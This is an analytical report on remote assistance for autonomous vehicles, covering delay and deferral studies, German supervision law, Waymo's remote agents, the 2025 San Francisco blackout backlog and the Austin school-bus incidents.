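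### Answers that arrive too late

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second.

| Delay | Example | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | The longest delay in LAVQA's collision tests | 6 m | 1 m |
| 4 s | The length of one of Hydra-MDP's stored paths | 56 m | 11 m |
| 30 s | From request to approval at the manhole cover | 417 m | 83 m |

If a remote assistant needs thirty seconds to approve a plan, a candidate plan that covers only the next four seconds will expire first. So when a planner's options diverge at 50 km/h, the assistant can't choose among them. The car has to slow down or stop by itself, and the assistant can then approve or choose a way to continue.

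Remote driving avoids the wait for an answer, but even at walking pace, a small delay can let a wheel cross the lane border. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator steered a vehicle directly at 1.2 metres a second with a delay of 500 milliseconds. On a banked road, the inner wheel crossed the border by 15 centimetres. With software that corrected for the delay, the wheel stayed at least 20 centimetres inside the lane in every condition tested.

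LAVQA deals with delay by estimating whether an answer will still be safe when it takes effect. For an action a, chosen at time t and carried out after a delay τ, its measure of safety is

S(a, τ) = probability that the car and other road users do not overlap at time t + τ

The action counts as safe if S is above 1 − λ, where λ is the tolerable risk. The operator sees an overhead map with high-risk areas in red. These areas grow with the delay, because other road users could have moved further by then. The questions come from templates and have short answers. For instance, the right answer to whether the car can pass a parked truck may change from "pass" to "hold" within moments.

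The tests compared a simulated operator who allowed for the delay with one who assumed every answer would take effect at once. The table gives the collision rates for both.

| Manoeuvre | 200 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 100% → 16% | 100% → 37% | 100% → 66% |
| Right turn | 80.8% → 9% | 82.8% → 34% | 97.3% → 72.8% |
| Left turn | 46% → 12% | 49% → 16.3% | 53.8% → 37.1% |

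The improvement at 200 milliseconds is large, but at 400 milliseconds the car still collided in most of the merges and right turns. Xie and colleagues define the delay as the human's thinking time plus the network delay. Even the longest delay in these tests is short for a person who has to understand an unfamiliar scene. The car approached the turns at an average of 18 metres a second, or 65 km/h. The simulated operator also read the risk perfectly and held the car back only when the risk exceeded 30%. The tests show that predicting the effect of a delay helps, but not whether people make better decisions with the map.

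The planner rejects only some stale answers. It discards a waypoint that the car has already passed or a manoeuvre that the car can't physically perform, but "pass the van" can still be physically possible after an oncoming car has made it unsafe. To catch that, the car has to reassess the risk when the answer arrives, and its own risk assessment may be what was in doubt when it asked for help.

A remote operator's usefulness depends on how long an answer stays valid as well as how quickly the operator responds. A gap in traffic can open or close in half a second, but a manhole cover that is safe to drive over will probably still be safe a minute later. A remote assistant can usefully tell a stopped car that the van ahead is parked and not waiting in a queue. The car can then use current sensor data to choose when to pass.

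### Instructions for a delivery robot

AURA works on pavements, where low speeds leave more time for instructions. A wheeled delivery robot normally follows satellite waypoints. An operator who intervenes can type an instruction such as "slow down", draw a rough path on the video image, or set an arrow for speed and direction. The robot then plans and steers by itself, though the operator can still take full manual control with a joystick.

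To estimate how much of the operator's time this would save, Ma and colleagues built an automatic judge that decides when a human would have to take over. It has two tests:

- **Collision risk:** more than 10% of the area that the robot would drive over, as seen in the camera image, overlaps with obstacles or other impassable ground.
- **Compliance:** a vision-language model finds that the robot's path doesn't follow the human's intention.

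For the compliance test, the judge compares the robot's path with the path a human operator took in the recording. A new trip has no such recording, so the judge can't be used to decide whether to call an operator.

The test used 29 recorded scenarios and assumed that each takeover lasts two seconds. The human was in control for 22.4% of the time when the robot had only waypoints, 12.5% with typed instructions and 7.7% with drawn paths. Typed instructions therefore cut the time under human control by 44%, which the paper wrongly reports as a drop in the frequency of takeovers. Separate takeovers rose from about 7 to 10 per minute. An operator who looks after several robots would be busy for less time but would have to switch between them more often, and understand a new scene each time.

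In a pilot study on 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, people controlled the robot for 1.73% of the time with AURA, compared with 9.74% for the best of the three other systems. But the robot was off track for a similar share of the distance, 10.5% with AURA and 11.3% with the other system. The reported rate of emergency interventions is 17 per 100 metres, or one every six metres. At walking pace, 1.73% of the time would allow only about a tenth of a second for each intervention, so either the rate has the wrong unit or the operator's time excludes these interventions. If the rate is right, somebody has to watch the robot constantly, and AURA saves little of the operator's time.

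### Choosing a path, drawing one and steering

People generally find it easier to choose a path than to create one. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars through road works. They chose one of up to three paths the car offered, set waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them.

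| Measure | Choosing a path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a 20-point scale | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Index of deviation from the lane centre | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Participants also left the most requests unfinished when they had to draw a path. Workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, whichever method they used. Lane deviation was lower partly because the car generated its paths according to the lanes. The car also handled collision avoidance, so the study didn't test whether people notice when an offered path is dangerous.

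In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml measured how long remote assistance takes. Eighteen people watched recordings of six traffic situations and tried three ways of helping the car. On average they took 28 seconds to classify an obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object, 34 seconds to draw a path and 36 seconds to set waypoints. These differences weren't statistically significant, though classifying led to a lower workload. The times fell with practice, but the same six situations came up in every round, so some of the improvement may come from remembering them. The recordings didn't change in response to participants' input, so mistakes had no consequences.

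Neither study included a steering wheel, and comparisons with remote driving are rare. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found only one study that compared specifying a path with steering directly. In that simulation, specifying a path was less affected by communication delay and slippery roads but took longer. Another comparison found that correcting what the car perceives was less mentally demanding than driving it. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) describes a test with a miniature vehicle, in which people preferred to set the path and speed separately, although a steering wheel was faster. For a stopped car, the lower workload and reduced exposure to communication delay are usually worth the extra seconds.

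A list of options can also omit the right one. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), fourteen people who had operated or helped develop remote-controlled vehicles tried a click-through interface with commands such as "bypass from left". All but one considered this approach realistic and desirable. One participant estimated that commands would be enough in 7 out of 10 cases, with the rest still needing manual driving. At a busy junction, four participants were reluctant to use the suggested U-turn because it would take the car off its planned route. An operator would face the same problem with a prediction set that contained no usable option.

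The time per request also limits how many cars one person can look after. Le Large and colleagues cite a report that staff at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, had to intervene every 2.5 miles. At an average speed of 15 miles an hour, that is six interventions an hour for each car. If each took 47 seconds, the time from request to handback at the manhole cover, an operator looking after a dozen cars would be busy for 56 minutes of every hour. Requests would often overlap, and cars would wait in traffic for an answer.

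None of these studies measured how often an operator approves a dangerous path, which is the error rate a deferral rule needs. To measure it in the van example, researchers would need to run a few hundred trials in which path A is sometimes safe and sometimes leads into an oncoming car that is only briefly visible in the video. They would then count how often people approved A when they should have chosen to wait.

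### Technical supervision in German law

Germany made this kind of approval part of its traffic law in 2021. According to BASt, the German federal road research institute, the Road Traffic Act assigns remote assistance to a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor must also respond to signals about the car's condition, take any necessary safety measures and contact the passengers after a minimal-risk stop. The law doesn't require constant monitoring of the trip, and its provisions on technical supervision don't cover remote driving.

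The law sets out a sequence much like the one at the concrete barrier. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a minimal-risk state. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may release a manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to assess it and it doesn't endanger traffic. Because the car stops first, the supervisor doesn't have to judge a gap in moving traffic with a delay of several seconds.

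The car also has to check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and return to a minimal-risk state. This protects only against human errors that the car can detect. If the supervisor releases a manoeuvre across a solid line to pass the van, and neither the supervisor nor the car can see an oncoming vehicle, the check won't stop the manoeuvre.

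## Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's remote staff do a similar job to Germany's technical supervisors, but the United States has no federal standard for it. By February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 driverless taxis in six US cities. Much of what outsiders know about its remote assistance comes from an inquiry that month by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026). In December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had sent more requests for help than its staff could answer.

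### How a Waymo car asks for advice

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. For example, if traffic cones are arranged unusually, it may ask which lane they close. The requests are often multiple-choice questions, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian. The agent who answers sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the agent can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

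The car treats the agent's answer as advice. It keeps driving itself while it waits, then checks the answer against its current sensor data and can delay or reject it. In an example from Waymo's reply to Markey, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says its cars also refuse unsafe suggestions, which LAVQA's planner doesn't do. Like the check in German law, this check works only for dangers that the car can detect. In Austin, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

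Waymo says that its cars sometimes request help as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed alone, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. This combines deferral with waiting, since the car sends a request early, keeps monitoring the road, and drops the request if the scene becomes clear first. The arrangement has little downside as long as a few more seconds of monitoring usually resolve the uncertainty.

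Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and only the US staff handle collisions and other complex events. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. A complete exchange, including the agent's time to look at the scene and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

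### What Waymo keeps secret

Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request remote assistance, or how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. It also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios, its internal procedures and any list of incidents involving remote assistance. It regards all of this as confidential business information. The other six companies also refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an analysis of the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

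Waymo argues that the total number of requests reveals little about its cars, because most requests are resolved without a human answering. The total would indeed exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Counting only the requests that a human answered would avoid this problem, but Waymo publishes neither number.

The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often the cars request help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents worked without pause, they could answer one request for every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be a tenth or a hundredth of that.

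The agents' error rate is also missing. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until they have retrained, so it presumably has at least an estimate of how often they are wrong. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including its training and daily operations, and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline on remote assistance. The audit is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

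Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, disputes the label of adviser. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that the agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The label affects the case for which driving licence they should hold. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local licence and trains them on US road rules, while Markey's office wants remote staff to hold US licences.

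### Other companies' answers and Tesla's remote driving

The companies differ in what they let their remote staff do. The table combines their letters with figures they later gave to Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
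| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's policy goes beyond remote assistance by letting operators drive a car directly once every other kind of help has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed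 angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Network delay matters much more for Tesla's kind of intervention. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, and at 10 mph a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. The office also criticises the extra 100 milliseconds of delay between Waymo's cars and its agents in the Philippines, but this is negligible for an agent who needs several seconds to read a question about a stationary car.

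Motional reported in its reply that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After improvements in changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share has fallen to about 6%. Because the mix of questions has changed so much, an error rate measured on Motional's agents in 2022 would be of little use for judging their answers today.

In replies written after the San Francisco blackout, Aurora and Zoox also described what they do when help is slow or scarce. If a specialist doesn't respond, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and can put fewer robotaxis into service or call in more people.

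### 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that 829 cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

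Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and it waits until the agent has dealt with the request. The following timeline draws on Waymo's filing and on *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the city's police, fire department and emergency managers.

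| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers take longer |
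| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about self-driving cars |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the state's rules class as needing outside help. These stops involved 829 cars, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled cars, both counting stops as cars.

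In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop. The system worked in most cases but still caused serious trouble, because a few stopped cars can block a junction.

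SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four. City officials believe their records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. They also concede it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

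### How a shared cause creates a backlog

Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour on an ordinary day, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. The cars then send about 17 requests a minute. Seventy agents can answer 140 a minute, so they have ample spare time. The requests come from unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van on one street and cones on another, so hundreds of cars are very unlikely to ask at once.

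In a blackout, hundreds of cars face the same problem at the same time. Watching the signal for longer doesn't help, because it stays dark. If each car requests help every five minutes, 1,000 cars send 200 requests a minute. The agents can still answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

It doesn't grow for ever, since a car that is already waiting sends no new request. If each car drives for five minutes after every answer, the number of cars standing still settles at

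fleet − (answers per minute × minutes of driving per answer) = 1,000 − 140 × 5 = 300

Agents are dealing with 70 of these cars, and the other 230 are in the queue. Each stop lasts a little over two minutes. The agents can keep only 700 cars moving, so adding cars to the fleet only increases the number standing still. If Waymo took 230 cars off the road, the queue would disappear and 700 cars would still be moving.

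These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If an agent needed only ten seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 420 requests a minute and no backlog would form. A backlog did form in the real blackout, so the cars must have sent more than 420 requests a minute, or answers took longer than ten seconds, or fewer than 70 agents were free. The last is quite possible, because the 70 agents serve every city where Waymo operates and may answer only the kinds of question for which they have a certificate.

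Delays on real streets are longer than the formula predicts. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may release a car that is still stuck behind another car waiting for an answer. Smith suspects that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and he thinks this could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

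KnowNo and SafePath have no protection against such a backlog, because they decide for one machine at a time and don't account for how long the human needs to respond. A low deferral rate gives little protection either, because it is an average. A rate of 1% could mean that one car in a hundred needs help at any moment, or that the whole fleet needs help at once for a quarter of an hour each day, which would require far more staff on standby.

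A queue makes asking for help less worthwhile because the car has to wait longer, as in the van example. Each request also delays all the cars behind it in the queue, which a rule designed for a single car doesn't take into account. A fleet-wide rule would require a stronger reason to ask as the queue gets longer, and would have cars with weaker reasons keep driving or pull off the road.

### Waiting in a junction

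When a Waymo car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. Axios reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and Smith considered this a possible explanation for the jams. Waymo, however, attributes the slow responses to the number of requests. If Waymo is right, the affected cars were still connected and waited where they were for an answer.

A car that waits in a junction could usually reach a safer place, so it has not made a minimal-risk stop. Smith has argued for four years that J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as such a stop. Under J3016, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without a human. Smith says level 3 is arguably the more accurate classification for a car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

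One fix would be a time limit. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the car would stop waiting and pull over, much as Aurora describes for its trucks. The car would have to request confirmation before entering the junction, because once it is in the middle, it can get out of the way only by making the move it asked about.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. It suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

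The queue calculation supports Koopman, since a smaller fleet would have left fewer cars stopped, with hardly any loss of service. But a suspension takes time to work. The city received most of its reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended rides, when cars still had to find parking or cross dark junctions on the way back to a depot. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. An operator would then have even less time to clear the streets.

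### Letting the cars proceed more decisively

Waymo's main remedy is to let its staff mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests at dark signals. Waymo says that this lets the cars cross "more decisively", and that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

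Marking a region helps because the cars all need the same information. A car that detects a dark signal can't easily determine whether the light has failed or the car has misread the scene. News of a power cut makes a failed light much more likely, and one person can send that news to the whole fleet instead of answering hundreds of cars separately. In the example above, the agents could keep up if requests fell by only 30%, from 200 to 140 a minute.

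Whether the cars are as safe without the confirmation depends on how often agents correctly refused a crossing. If agents had reviewed all 7,000 crossings and prevented one dangerous crossing in every 1,000, seven dangerous crossings would now go ahead. If agents had approved every crossing, the checks would have caused delays without any benefit. Waymo has not published the figures. Its decision to reduce the checks suggests it thinks they added little safety, at least in a known outage.

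The new arrangement also creates a shared risk, because a wrong or outdated mark gives every car in the region the same wrong information. Even a correct mark covers only the signal, not police officers directing traffic by hand, as they did at some of the dark junctions in December. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because robotaxis had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that crosses dark junctions with fewer checks has to be especially good at noticing an officer.

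Waymo said less about its capacity to handle other emergencies. At a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption and said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, they declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have more capacity. The fleet had 4,488 cars in November, about 50% more than in February, so the same number of agents would now serve 64 cars each.

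### Later disruptions

Two later events also affected many cars at once, but neither was a power cut, so they didn't test the outage mark. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. Waymo said the batteries had died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic. Neither more decisive software nor more remote agents would have helped, because the cars had to be towed.

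On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This is close to what Koopman had recommended. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A storm is an easier test than a blackout in one respect, because it comes with a forecast.

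### Rules on remote assistance

Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a California law from 2024, has required companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's line. The line had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. A disaster that leads many cars to request help will probably also bring many phone calls, so the company has to staff for both at once.

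San Francisco has asked the state's utilities commission to go further and have companies draw up emergency plans scaled to their fleet size, practise them with city agencies, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address.

Federal officials have mostly focused on how the cars behave around emergency crews. The Department of Transportation urged developers to keep their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on new safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). KQED's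 *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, announced a bill the same month on company hotlines and training for first responders.

On 31 March 2026 Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate how companies use remote staff. He also announced a bill that would set standards for where these staff work, what qualifications they need, how long the network delay may be and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules could show how often cars request help. A limit on network delay would not have prevented the jams in San Francisco, because signals reached agents in a fraction of a second and the cars then waited for an agent to be free.

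## The Austin school bus: a wrong answer from a human

In the San Francisco blackout, answers came too late. Three weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, released a preliminary account in March. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a westbound school bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right lane of a five-lane street to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and it had extended both stop arms. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The account describes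 the events in this order:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stops for the bus, before any other vehicle does.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sends remote assistance a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it follows.

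Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days after the account, went further than the evidence. The agent's answer was wrong, but the wording of the question, the video and the car's handling of the answer may all have contributed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028. NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*).

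### From the question to the answer

The car correctly stopped in a through lane before it requested help, because its software had enough evidence of a stopped school bus. Other drivers kept going. The car then asked a human a factual question, and its software chose how to act on the answer.

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "no" could mean that the vehicle was some other kind of bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights. Driving on is much safer in some of these cases than in others. The question also didn't mention the stop arms or nearby children. The NTSB doesn't report whether the agent could have answered "can't tell".

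NTSB also hasn't described what the agent had on the screen. Waymo's agents normally get live video that they can rewind. The three cars that passed the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, so they may have briefly blocked the view, and a strobing light is dark part of the time. An agent who watched other cars pass the bus might also have concluded that passing was allowed. But the stop arms stayed out, so the agent should have seen them by looking longer, if the picture was clear enough.

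In its reply to Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Waymo says that it tests applicants for colour blindness and that agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live. If Waymo followed its own rules, this agent had passed a test on this type of request.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether network delay had made the agent's information outdated. Lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation for the wrong answer, because the agent worked in Michigan and the staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. Delay also seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived.

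### Why the car didn't reject the answer

Markey's office also asked why the car followed unsafe guidance. All seven companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office concluded that the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim.

When an agent proposes a path, the car can check it fairly easily against the obstacles its sensors detect. The "No" in Austin was harder to check because it changed the car's information about the scene. Passing a bus with no active signals is legal, and the lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

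To reject this answer, the software would have had to weigh it against the car's own evidence that the signals were on. NTSB doesn't report how strong that evidence was or how the software combined it with the answer. So although the software didn't reject the answer, the incident doesn't establish that it was unable to.

### If the car had stayed where it was

The car could have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms or drove away, which would probably have taken about a minute. In another Austin incident, on 1 December 2025, a school bus stood with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it, according to a complaint quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

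Waiting would hardly have delayed anyone else. The Waymo car was on the other side of the street, so it couldn't block the bus, and the drivers behind the car had to stop for the bus anyway. Unlike at a dark traffic signal, waiting would also have resolved the uncertainty, because a school bus moves on once the children have boarded.

The exception is a bus that has parked for the day with its lights off. A car that waits for it to move could block a lane for hours, so an agent's answer is useful. The car could therefore stand still for two or three minutes before asking, by which time most buses at a stop would have left. The NTSB doesn't give the times of the question and the answer, so it isn't clear how long the car waited in Austin.

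### One wrong answer and no error rate

In Austin, the car was stopped and obeying the law until a human answered, and it broke the law right afterwards. SafePath assumes that the human is safe, and one such case is enough to show that this isn't always true. It is less certain that the car would have stayed stopped without the answer, because Waymo's software had driven on from other school buses without human input.

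This case alone doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. The rate also depends on how many times agents answered the same question about a bus whose signals were on. One mistake would be an error rate of 1% in 100 answers but 0.01% in 10,000. Even with a known total, a single mistake would leave the long-run rate uncertain. For example, one error in 1,000 answers is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.56%, at 95% confidence.

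The incident is also not a random sample of agents' work. It became public because the bus had cameras. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had installed them on all 519 of its buses. If an agent wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer and nobody records a violation.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked for much of the missing data five weeks before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and when the car requested remote help in each incident. It also asked for video of any help the car received, and for the criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. The regulator could use the answers to separate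 the agents' errors from the software's, but it would still need the cases in which an agent answered correctly.

### The incidents the software caused alone

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the January incident, and the company attributed this to its software, not to remote agents. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software has features that keep the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on.

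Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. It installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 cars.

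The table lists the incidents on which some detail is public.

| Date | What happened | Was an agent involved? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025, Atlanta | The car stops, then drives around the front of the bus near students who are getting off | No agent mentioned |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations linked to the recalled software | Waymo blames the software |
| 1 December 2025, Austin | The car passes after the bus has flashed its lights for nearly a minute | Not disclosed |
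| 12 January 2026, Austin | The car stops, asks, and passes after a wrong "No" | Yes |
| 14 January 2026, Austin | The car passes a bus on a special-needs route | Not disclosed |
| 25 March 2026, Austin | The car passes while children are boarding | Not disclosed |

The Atlanta description comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The January incident is the only one in the table publicly known to have involved an agent. Agents may also have been involved in the incidents marked "Not disclosed", so their share of the violations could be anything from one case to a large part of those after the correction.

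The violations continued after the correction. Austin had documented 19 by 24 November and 23 by the time NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, which will examine whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo finished the correction. In one Austin violation, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

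The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1. NHTSA treats its total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Any repeated violations after a recall would still mean the correction was incomplete.

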